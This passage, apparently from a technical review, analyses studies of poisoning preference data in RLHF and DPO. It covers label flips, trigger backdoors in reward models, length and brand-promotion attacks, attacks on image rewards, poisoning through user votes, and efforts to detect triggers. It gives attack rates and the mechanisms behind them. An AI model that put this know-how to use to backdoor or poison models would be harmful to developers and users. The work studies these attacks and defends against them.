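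The linear model was almost as accurate as the network, ordering 91.5% of honest test pairs correctly compared with 92.3%, a difference of four pairs out of 500. A developer choosing between them on clean accuracy would have picked the network, even though an attacker needed only half as many flips against it.

A likely reason is how closely each model fitted its training data. On honest labels, the network reproduced every preference in the training set, while the linear model reproduced 92.3%. A network this flexible can fit the false labels by raising the scores of a few reviews without changing the rest. The linear model applies the same weights to every review, so raising a few scores also shifts others, and the honest labels on those other reviews limit the change. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

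A theoretical result from Kusaka and colleagues suggests the same thing. They prove that an attacker who knows which features the model will end up with needs no more label flips when training can change the features than when those features are fixed. They also find that richer features never reduce the number of flips an attack needs, but this applies only to fixed features, so it doesn't conflict with the Amazon result. Neither theorem describes the experiment exactly, because both concern reaching one particular reward function, and a seller would accept many.

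The twofold difference is worth taking seriously, but it comes from one dataset of 4,500 comparisons, one linear model and one network. The best attack on the linear model estimated each label's effect, while the best attack on the network used resemblance. A better attack on either model could widen the gap or close it. The linear model was simple but not transparent, because a person cannot tell what a BERT feature measures by looking at its weight. The experiment supports the idea that a less flexible model can resist flips better, but it provides no evidence about decision trees or about whether a person reading the model would have noticed the error.

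### From a wrong score to a changed policy

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with the poisoned language reward models. They picked one target answer at random. With honest labels, the policy chose it less than 1% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Policy chose the target answer |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 300) | 93% |
| 3% (about 900) | 93.5% |
| 5% (about 1,500) | 99% |

So the error persisted through the second stage of training, at a smaller percentage than the 5% Rando and Tramèr needed for their policy. The two percentages are hard to compare because making a policy give one fixed answer is a much narrower aim than making it comply with harmful requests of every kind. The target was also easier than in the reward-model test, where it had started at the bottom of the ranking. The smallest percentage tested was 1%, so the experiment does not show whether the 90 flips that corrupted the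 reward model would also have changed the policy.

Changing a policy's general habits takes more flipped labels than changing a single answer. In *RLHFPoison*, an overlapping team used LLaMA-7B and the larger version of the same safety dataset to make a policy write longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, favours flips that reward length without contradicting clear safety judgements. With 5% of labels flipped, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 73% of answers were longer than those of the honestly trained policy. Randomly flipping comparisons that the longer answer had lost raised the average only to 74 tokens.

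The attack failed when 1% of the labels were poisoned, and the researchers put the minimum at about 3%. This fits the theory that an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the labels, rather than a fixed number, when honest comparisons contradict the error throughout the data. The reward model trained on honest labels preferred the shorter answer in 58% of test pairs, so the false labels had to counter a widespread preference for brevity.

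The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%, so it had little overall preference for length. Even so, the policy's answers became 36% longer. A change that looks minor in a test of the reward model can have a large effect on a policy trained against it. Yet of three reward models that the team trained for different lengths of time, the one with the strongest preference for long answers produced the policy with the shortest answers.

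The share of harmful answers from the policy rose by about a third after the attack, from 7.4% to 9.9%, though the researchers conclude that the attack preserved safety. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell by only one point, from 70% to 69%, so a developer who monitored the policy's answers would have had a better chance of noticing a problem than one who tested only the reward model.

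The attack also worked on LLaMA-13B, where 74% of answers became longer, and on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where 69% did. It largely failed on an older model, OPT-6.7B, where 50% became longer. In a separate test, the team taught LLaMA-7B to use exclamation marks, which appeared in 76% of its answers instead of 2%.

### Tests on later models

These experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and later work repeats only parts of them. In 2025, Kusaka and colleagues found that the length attack, before they reduced the number of flips, made answers 25% to 163% longer on Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 2. The largest model changed least on one dataset and most on the other, so larger models were not consistently more resistant. However, they tested DPO rather than a separate reward model.

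*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studied an attacker who controls the training software. A customer supplies comparisons meant to reduce hate speech, and the software flips labels on those that contain it. The attack was new, but the reward models were old and small. When the software flipped every relevant label, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.4% for a model based on GPT-2 and from 65.7% to 59.1% for one based on DistilBERT. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by one and two points respectively. The customer might not notice even the larger drops, because the same software trains the reward model and there may be no model trained on the original labels to compare it with.

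A more recent test suggests that a model can learn a false preference without reliably acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI. After DPO training, the models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those comparisons, but expressed that hostility much less reliably when answering new prompts. The researchers suggest this is because DPO rewards the gap between two answers without directly making the preferred one likely.

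*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards has no preference labels to flip. It cites work showing that such training can still be poisoned in other ways when untrusted computers generate the answers.

None of these studies repeats the 0.3% result on a recent reward model. For now, the figure comes from one run on one repetitive dataset with a model from 2023, so developers have little basis for treating it as the share of data an attacker usually needs to poison.

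### Image rewards and honest labels

An attacker may not need false labels if the reward model represents an outcome differently from how human judges see it. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with models that generate images from text. Its reward model learned a score from the output of CLIP, a public neural network that turns images and text into lists of numbers.

In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker controls the labels. For example, the attacker adds comparisons for prompts about old people in which a picture of someone with glasses is labeled as better than one of someone without. The researchers call the words that set off the effect "triggers", but these are ordinary words that appear in many legitimate prompts, so the attack resembles promoting a visual feature across a whole class of prompts.

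In the other version, the attacker supplies only the pictures, and an annotator labels them honestly. The attacker alters an ordinary picture so that it looks much the same to a person, but CLIP represents it like a picture with the promoted feature. When the annotator prefers the altered picture, the reward model learns to reward the promoted feature, and rechecking the label would not help because it is correct.

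In one test, poisoned comparisons made up 3% of the data and the attacker controlled the labels. For prompts used in training, 80% to 100% of the resulting pictures of old people had glasses, compared with about 10% after honest training. For new prompts, the range was 34% to 89%. The researchers' claim of success in every configuration is generous. In the weakest case, an attempt to add blood to pictures of traffic accidents, blood appeared in 6% of pictures for new prompts, compared with 2% after honest training.

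The honest-label version was somewhat weaker, with success rates of 73% to 83% from altered pictures, compared with 92% to 100% from control of the labels. Some attacks that poisoned 1% of the data did better than attacks that poisoned 3%. The researchers attributed this partly to randomness in training, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The honest-label result depends on assumptions about how annotators behave and what the attacker knows. The researchers call the alterations imperceptible, but they measured this with image-similarity scores, not by asking people. They also generated the competing picture at lower-quality settings so that annotators would probably reject it, though real annotators might not always do so. The attack also depends on knowing how the reward model represents images. Duan and colleagues' attacker did not know the reward model itself but used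 CLIP to design the pictures, and the developer kept CLIP fixed during training. The attack might be weaker if the developer used a private encoder or retrained a public one, because the reward model would then represent images differently from the way the attacker assumed.

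## Reward errors that appear only with a trigger

The 212 false labels in the opening case came from a larger experiment by Rando and Tramèr, who were the first to measure a backdoor in a language reward model in detail. They varied the number of false labels and the size of the model, then tested whether the backdoor carried over to the policy.

### The attacker and the data

The dishonest annotator controls the prompts and the labels but cannot write or edit the replies, which come from a model without safety training. The annotator aims to create a universal backdoor, in which the trigger unlocks harmful answers to any request, even on topics the annotator never wrote about.

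For the reward model r, success means that both of these hold:

r(prompt, safe reply) > r(prompt, harmful reply)

r(prompt + trigger, harmful reply) > r(prompt + trigger, safe reply)

The earlier linear example needed a ready-made feature that marked bad replies to prompts containing the trigger. A neural reward model has to learn that feature from the false labels.

Collecting new labels would have cost too much, so the researchers edited the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had published. They picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels on the two replies. A real attacker's harmful requests would not stand out in such a project, because its annotators are supposed to write them.

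The researchers used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then turned it into a reward model.

### What 212 false labels did to the reward model

The table gives the share of about 2,200 test pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
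|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

(The paper's text once gives the smallest share as 0.05%, but if 4,253 comparisons are 10% of the data, 212 are 0.5%.)

Clean accuracy barely changed, even when a tenth of the data was poisoned. With this many test pairs, chance alone can shift an accuracy by about two points either way, and no difference between the poisoned and honest models in the columns without the trigger is larger than that.

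Accuracy with the trigger stopped falling at just under 30% because the trigger was already reversing almost all of the models' orderings. A model that orders 74.1% of pairs correctly without the trigger would score 25.9% if the trigger reversed every ordering, and the 7B model with 10% poisoning scored 27.2%. On a scale from no effect to complete reversal, 212 false labels moved the 7B model about 65% of the way and the 13B model about 60%.

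The rewards also suggest that the trigger reversed the model's preferences. As poisoning increased, the pairs that the model ordered most confidently without the trigger became the ones it misordered most confidently with it. A trigger that only confused the model would have pushed the reward differences towards zero and the accuracy towards 50%.

### Choosing the comparisons and the trigger

Rando and Tramèr also tested two attackers who chose which comparisons to poison. One poisoned the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on honest labels. The other poisoned only conversations about a single topic, such as murder. The figures are the 7B reward model's accuracies when the trigger is present.

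| Comparisons poisoned | Random choice | Largest gap in harm | One topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

The researchers call the three attacks comparable. The gaps at 0.5% and 3% are too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs, but they go in opposite directions, so careful selection gave no consistent advantage. A developer therefore gains little by controlling which replies an annotator sees if the annotator still writes the prompts. Limiting each annotator to one topic would not contain the damage either, because the attacker who wrote about one topic corrupted scores on test prompts about many others.

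Six other triggers, including a single token, a readable phrase and a meaningless string, gave similar results, but all of them were rare or absent in honest prompts. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, an early version of *RLHFPoison*, instead used a common way of opening a question as the trigger for longer answers. The poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the honest policy for 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of prompts without it. The second figure would be about 50% if the poisoning had no effect there, so a little of the preference for length may have spread to prompts without the trigger.

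### Following the error into the policy

The researchers then trained 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested each policy on 224 new prompts, with and without the trigger. They then removed the trigger and scored the replies with a reward model trained on honest labels, so any difference in score came from the replies alone.

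The universal backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes only once the researchers had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, and it became stronger at 10%. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be too much for a real attacker to poison, but early in the Anthropic project, the busiest workers each supplied nearly that share on average.

The reward model's accuracy does not explain why the threshold was where it was. When 4% of the comparisons were poisoned, the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger had already fallen to 30.4%, close to the 28.2% at 5%.

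On prompts without the trigger, the policies' average reward stayed about the same, but their replies changed. In the paper's samples, the 7B policy with 10% poisoning answers harmful requests without the trigger with only an ellipsis. The unpoisoned policy often replies only "Sorry, what?", so a developer might attribute the ellipsis to clumsy safety training.

Running PPO over the prompts twice made 3% poisoning enough to implant a backdoor, although a weaker one than a single pass at 5% produced. Two passes at 3% trained the policy on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, and one pass at 5% on about 2,130, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the percentage of poisoned prompts matters more than the number used in training. But the policy trained at 5% also had a more thoroughly corrupted reward model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the percentage from that of the reward model.

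The other change was to poison only one topic. The resulting backdoor worked well on new prompts about that topic and poorly on others, even though poisoning a single topic had corrupted the reward model's scores much more widely.

The researchers also credit PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, with helping the attack spread to new prompts. When they trained 7B models only to imitate the preferred replies, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger did not produce harmful answers to new prompts.

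### Why a reward error can fade during policy training

An attacker who corrupts the reward model can influence the policy only through the scores that model gives to the policy's replies. The reward model cannot reward a harmful reply until the policy happens to write one. Suppose the policy writes a harmful reply to 1% of prompts with the trigger. In one pass with one reply per prompt, 212 poisoned prompts would produce about two harmful replies, and 2,130 would produce about 21. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of other prompts train the same policy to refuse.

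This can be put more exactly. Let h be the probability that the policy answers a prompt with the trigger harmfully, and let Δ be the extra reward for doing so. At the start of training, the average reward rises with the log-odds of a harmful reply at the rate

h(1 − h)Δ

The penalty for drifting from the starting model has no effect on this rate yet, because the policy has not moved. The rate is about 0.01Δ if h is 0.01 and 0.21Δ, or 21 times as fast, if h is 0.3. Rewarded harmful replies also make further ones more likely, so the behaviour can stay rare for most of a training run and then spread quickly. Training that stops after one pass may end before this happens, which would explain why the backdoor appears suddenly at 5% and why a second pass succeeds at 3%.

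Longer training has a limit too. The policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty multiplies the starting odds of a harmful reply by

e^(Δ/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.3 and Δ = 1, the odds rise 28-fold, which takes a harmful-reply rate of 1% to 22%. With Δ = 0.3, they rise only 2.7-fold and the rate stays below 3%. A reward model can therefore put the harmful reply first in most pairs and still have little influence on the policy if the margins are small. Margins grew with the poisoning rate in Rando and Tramèr's reward models, which is a further reason for a larger budget to help.

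Even the 5% result depends on the developer using the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy. Bai and colleagues did this, so the attacker's prompts, including the triggers, appeared again during PPO. If a developer wrote new prompts for PPO, the trigger would probably never appear in them, and the reward model's error would then not affect the policy.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. This can explain only a small part of the resistance. Disagreement affects the labels, but the reward model learned the error from just 0.5% of them. The error faded in the second stage, which uses no labels.

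In *The Alignment Illusion*, a revised version of their *BADREWARD* study of image models, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that repeated reinforcement learning updates amplify a small reward error, and report success rates of up to 97%. This seems at first to contradict the analysis above, but some of the features they promoted were already fairly common. For example, honestly trained models drew glasses on about 10% of old people. At h = 0.1, the rate in the formula is about nine times the rate at h = 0.01, so training has many more early examples to reinforce.

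### The policy's head start

Rando and Tramèr's policies may also have started with a larger h than policies trained on unpoisoned data would have. Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned comparisons in the data for the imitation stage, so the policies had already been trained to give the attacker's preferred replies to prompts with the trigger before PPO began. The researchers report in a footnote that the attack also works when the imitation data are unpoisoned, but they give no figures.

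*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* casts doubt on that footnote. The study used the same harmlessness comparisons with newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, and poisoned the two stages separately. When the imitation data were unpoisoned, adding the trigger to 5% of the reward model's comparisons and flipping their labels had almost no effect on the policy after PPO.

When the researchers poisoned only the imitation data, changing 2% of 4,500 refusals (about 90), the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. PPO with an unpoisoned reward model then brought compliance close to zero. When they poisoned the reward model as well, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. For Llama-3 8B, poisoning about 22 refusals was enough to make replies to prompts with the trigger clearly more harmful after PPO with the reward model trained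 with 5% poisoning.

The formulas above fit this pattern. Poisoned imitation data raise h, and a poisoned reward model then makes Δ positive. If h starts at 0.3 instead of 0.01, the 28-fold rise in the odds takes the harmful-reply rate to 92%.

The imitation result also conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's finding that imitation alone did not produce a universal backdoor. A likely reason is that the newer study used stronger examples. It replaced refusals with detailed, compliant answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr could use only the worse of two existing replies, which might be vague or only mildly unsafe.

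For the attack to work, the two poisoned stages have to share a trigger. When they used different triggers in Llama-3 8B, the reward model's trigger had a nearly negligible effect after PPO and the imitation trigger had no measurable effect. Independent attackers would be unlikely to help each other by accident. But a single annotator can poison both stages if the developer reuses preferred replies as examples to imitate. Drawing those examples from a separate source would remove that advantage.

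This does not settle whether a poisoned reward model is enough by itself. The newer study's PPO runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and a different drift penalty or a longer run could change the result. Model size may also matter. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the reward comparisons poisoned, while the 4B and 8B models did not. Rando and Tramèr had found no difference between 7B and 13B models.

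### A competition to find the triggers

If accuracy on clean data does not reveal the poisoning, a developer might search for the trigger directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested how well this works. The organisers trained five LLaMA-2 7B chatbots, each with a different trigger, and asked entrants to find a short string for each one that made its replies as harmful as possible. A reward model trained on honest labels scored the replies. An entry's final score was the sum of its average rewards on the five chatbots, and lower was better.

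| String added to the prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |
| Best team | −33.4 |
| Second team | −29.7 |
| Third team | −20.4 |
| Nothing | 12.0 |

Compared with adding nothing, the best team's strings had 91% of the effect of the planted triggers, and the second team's had 84%. The second team recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. Of the twelve entries, the bottom four did about as well as random strings or worse.

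A string can draw out harmful replies without being the planted trigger. For one chatbot, the best team's string drew out worse replies than the trigger did but shared no tokens with it. A developer who blocked such a string might leave the real backdoor in place.

The contest was also easier than a real investigation would be. Entrants knew that every chatbot had a backdoor, and the organisers had poisoned 25% of the comparisons, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr found necessary. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English. The two leading teams relied on comparing the five chatbots, which shared a starting model but had different triggers. Developers seldom have such a set of models. They would also need an unpoisoned reward model to judge the replies, and they may have only the poisoned one. Rando and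 colleagues leave open whether the methods would work at lower poisoning rates.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

Since 2025, researchers have published little on triggers in larger reward models. The largest reward model in the trigger experiments described here is still the 13B one from 2023. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used newer models of up to 8B parameters, but it mainly measured the policy.

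*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests two strong recent reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, only with reworded replies and added phrases. Its backdoor test uses Rando and Tramèr's earlier 7B model with 10% poisoning. The researchers passed the model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier using those features could tell pairs with the trigger from pairs without it 92.7% of the time on the Anthropic data, compared with 54.3% using the raw activity. Suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the correct order in 95% of the reversed pairs. But the researchers needed examples containing the trigger to train the classifier and choose the features, so the method is less useful to a developer who hasn't yet found the trigger.

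Much of the other recent work concerns language models trained directly on preferences. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models and found that a backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to plant a backdoor that responds to violent requests written in an angry tone, so there is no single trigger string for a developer to find.

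## Attacks on DPO and on live user feedback

Rando and Tramèr's reward model learned the backdoor when 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned, but corrupting the policy took about 5%, so the second stage of training gave some protection. DPO has no second stage, and if the protection came from the separate reward model, attackers should need far fewer false labels against DPO.

### How a false label acts on a DPO policy

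In symbols, the implicit reward that DPO gives to reply y for prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy's probability of writing the reply and π₀ is the starting model's. A reply has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. Each step on a comparison raises the log-probability of the recorded winner and lowers the loser's, with strength

β / (1 + e^(r(winner) − r(loser)))

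All implicit rewards start at zero in DPO, so each comparison's gradient is initially scaled by β/2, whether the comparison is true or false and however often the policy would write either reply. PPO can reward a harmful reply only after the policy writes one, whereas a false comparison in DPO supplies the harmful reply along with the preference.

Suppose the policy comes to give a false label a probability of 88%, which means that the two implicit rewards differ by 2. With β = 0.1, the ratio of the false winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If both replies are 100 tokens long, it is enough for each token of the winner to become about 10% more likely and each token of the loser about 10% less likely. With β = 1, the ratio has to grow by a factor of only 7.4, so the same false label changes the policy much less.

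In theory, removing the reward model would make little difference if training ran to completion. DPO derives its implicit reward by rearranging the formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model, so ideal RLHF and DPO runs on the same comparisons would produce the same policy. On this view, the protection in Rando and Tramèr's experiment came from PPO stopping well short of that policy.

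Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF, which seems to conflict with this, but much of that advantage comes from how they penalise large weights. They penalise the reward weights in RLHF and the change in policy weights in DPO. When both methods use the same features, the reward weights are β times the change in policy weights, so the same penalty strength λ is 1/β² times as severe for DPO, or 100 times when β is 0.1. Their result shows that a strong penalty can protect a DPO policy, but not that DPO is safer than RLHF under an equivalent penalty.

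### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO with the harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr had used. They added a trigger to some prompts, flipped the labels and trained three 7-billion-parameter models. They chose which comparisons to poison either at random or by first training a policy on honest labels and picking those with the largest differences in implicit reward.

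The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made replies to 200 test prompts, as scored by a reward model trained on honest labels. All the policies were trained for five passes through the data.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

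The researchers conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, is enough when the attacker selects them well. GPT-4's ratings of the Llama 2 replies support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness was 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. But on Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison. Selection reduced the amount of poison needed about fourfold on all three models, while the eightfold reduction, from 4% to 0.5%, is less certain.

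The result also depends on the length of training. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 policy with 0.5% selected poison at 2.09, barely above the 1.99 it gave the policy with the same amount of random poison. Rando and Tramèr's 5% result came from a single pass of PPO, so the extra training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger.

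When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, DPO was no easier to attack than PPO. Both attacks required poisoning about 4% to 5% of the data, so removing the reward model did not by itself reduce the amount of poison needed. DPO became easier to attack when the attacker selected which comparisons to poison. Selection had given Rando and Tramèr no consistent benefit when they attacked a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages make this kind of selection less effective. Testing that would require training with both methods on the same selected comparisons, which neither study did.

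An attacker would need the whole dataset and a similar model to make this selection. The best comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other models, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. A dataset's publisher could meet these conditions more easily than a paid annotator, especially if the developer started from a public model.

Making the Mistral policy harmful on ordinary prompts, without a trigger, required poisoning about 25% of the data, even when the attacker selected which examples to poison. This attack needs much more poisoned data than a backdoor because honest comparisons throughout the dataset train the model against it. The anomaly filters that the researchers tested did not reliably catch the poisoned examples.

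### Preferring a reply without writing it

DPO can learn a false preference that seldom affects what the policy writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, for example, the attack succeeded on only 30% of new test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. This can happen because DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. If the preferred reply's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected reply's falls by 25, the gap grows by 20, but the policy has become less likely to write either one.

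DPO on unpoisoned comparisons can also deactivate a backdoor planted earlier in training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that after poisoned imitation data had planted a backdoor, this training made replies with and without the trigger similarly harmless. DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, which gives both attackers and developers more direct influence over it.

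### Twenty-two models and two attacks

*PoisonBench* trained 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters using DPO and compared them. In one attack, the researchers added a trigger to the prompts and used a language model to rewrite the preferred replies to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. These examples made up 3% of a public dataset. The other attack poisoned 5% of a different dataset by adding a trigger and reversing preferences about helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or following instructions.

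The table covers model families tested at more than one size. The mention column gives the percentage-point rise in the share of replies that named the target. The quality column gives the fall in the score from a separate reward model. Both are averages over four targets, with the trigger present.

| Family and sizes | Rise in mentions | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
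| Qwen-1.5: 4B, 14B | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| Llama-2: 7B, 13B | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma-2: 2B, 9B | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| OLMo: 1B, 7B | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Yi-1.5: 6B, 9B | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

The researchers conclude that the effect of model size is mixed. That is true of the mentions, but in the attack on quality, the larger model lost more in every family. Larger models may start with higher scores and so have more to lose, but these results are no reason to expect size to protect a model.

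A low score in this table is weak evidence that a model can resist poisoning, because a different trigger may work much better. In Llama-3-8B, the attack raised mentions of Tesla by only 6 points with one trigger but by 97 points with another.

The benchmark also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with that share. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

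ln(mention rate) = 143.37 × (poisoned share) − 7.41

Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The researchers take this to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but the formula suggests that a minimal amount has little effect for this target. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise mentions from 0.06% of replies to 0.07%, and poisoning 3% would raise them to about 4.5%. This kind of formula also cannot hold for every amount of poison, since the equivalent one for Trump gives an impossible mention rate of 189% when 3% of the data is poisoned.

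Some backdoors spread to related triggers, which could affect ordinary users. The researchers added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only comparisons dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year appeared in training. A policy with such a backdoor could pass its tests before release and get worse later without anyone deliberately supplying a trigger.

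Other algorithms that train directly on preferences gave similar results. On Llama-2-7B, quality fell by an average of 30 points with DPO and between 28 and 29 points with three alternatives. One of the three had been designed for noisy labels, but random noise is an easier problem than deliberate poisoning. With a fourth alternative, IPO, which is meant to reduce overfitting, the average fall was 23 points. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) has since proposed versions of DPO designed to withstand deliberately flipped labels.

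### Promoting brands and opinions through injected comparisons

*Best-of-Venom* tested whether the publisher of a preference dataset could make a model praise or criticise something without using a trigger. The targets were Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 to rewrite good replies so that they mentioned the target favourably or unfavourably. They then added comparisons in which these replies won, 3,500 to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%).

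This attack went through a separate reward model. On the smaller dataset, a reward model trained on honest data scored the promotional reply above the original good reply in 22% of test pairs. The poisoned models did so in 88%, while their clean accuracy stayed at 71.8%.

The policy training used best-of-N sampling instead of PPO. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 replies, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the language model learned to imitate it. The researchers repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of replies. Of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset, 18 succeeded. Of the 12 attacks meant to spread praise, 10 put it in at least 95% of replies, but criticism was harder to spread.

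Writing many replies to each prompt weakens the protection that PPO gave in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. If the model mentions the target in a fraction h of its replies, the chance that at least one of 32 replies contains a mention is

1 − (1 − h)^32

For h = 1%, this is 28%, so a reward model that always picked the mention would raise the mention's frequency to that level in one round and to nearly 100% in the next.

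Real reward models are less consistent. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the language model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its replies before best-of-N training began. The poisoned imitation data had helped raise the rate of mentions. The researchers infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for names that the language model already mentions often.

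They also had an honest reward model rank the poisoned language model's replies. It picked few promotional replies until most of the replies contained the target. This supports using separate sources for the imitation data and the preference labels, although the researchers did not continue training with the honest model's choices. A developer would also easily notice the strongest attacks, because they inserted the target into nearly every reply, including replies to unrelated questions.

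### What one user's votes can change

Hillel and colleagues simulated a chatbot user who writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to give a false answer, then votes for the false answers. Training on those votes could affect everyone who uses the updated model, so they tested it on ordinary questions without the attacker's instructions.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. In a typical run, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. In tests, such prompts produced the false answer 47% of the time with a Qwen model and 68% with Zephyr. At those rates, collecting 200 approving votes would take roughly 290 to 430 attempts, which one person could make.

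The effect depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question:

| What the votes supported | False or insecure option chosen | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal is real | 51–65%, up from 5% | Little or none |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or none |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | In 60% of answers |

The questions in the middle column offered a true and a false statement, or secure and insecure code. A rate of 51% means the model had become about equally likely to choose either option, not that it had fully learned the false claim. In open-ended answers, the false facts had little effect even when the researchers poisoned 2,000 of 5,000 examples. When they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000, the false facts appeared in 16% of answers. The evidence that a single user can plant false facts is therefore much stronger for multiple-choice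 tests than for ordinary conversation.

Insecure code is a more practical concern. The researchers suggest that it spread to open-ended answers because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so the votes only had to change which one it tended to write. Planting a new fact also requires overriding what the model has already learned.

Adding honest votes on other subjects did not reliably weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The honest votes did not contradict the false claim, so the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as it did for a rare trigger in the linear example. But 10,000 votes is a small number for a popular chatbot, and the study does not show whether 100 poisoned votes would still matter among millions.

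The attack was much weaker with DPO. With the same poisoned share, the researchers report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. They call the effects comparable to those with KTO, but the figures don't support that. The weaker result further suggests that direct training on preferences doesn't give every false vote a large effect.

Because the attacker's prompts supplied the false statements, a company could exclude votes on replies that mostly repeat the prompt. This would also remove some honest votes, such as those on editing or translation, and would not stop a user who found false answers that the model gave on its own.

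### Votes and AI judges in later systems

Companies also have reasons unrelated to sabotage for limiting how directly votes affect training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a conversational AI system in production, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as direct rewards, because users often skipped voting on clarifying questions and voted at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. The developers used the predicted votes only as one score among others for ranking several replies, which limits the effect of false votes. However, *Best-of-Venom* shows that repeatedly training on the top-ranked replies can still amplify an error.

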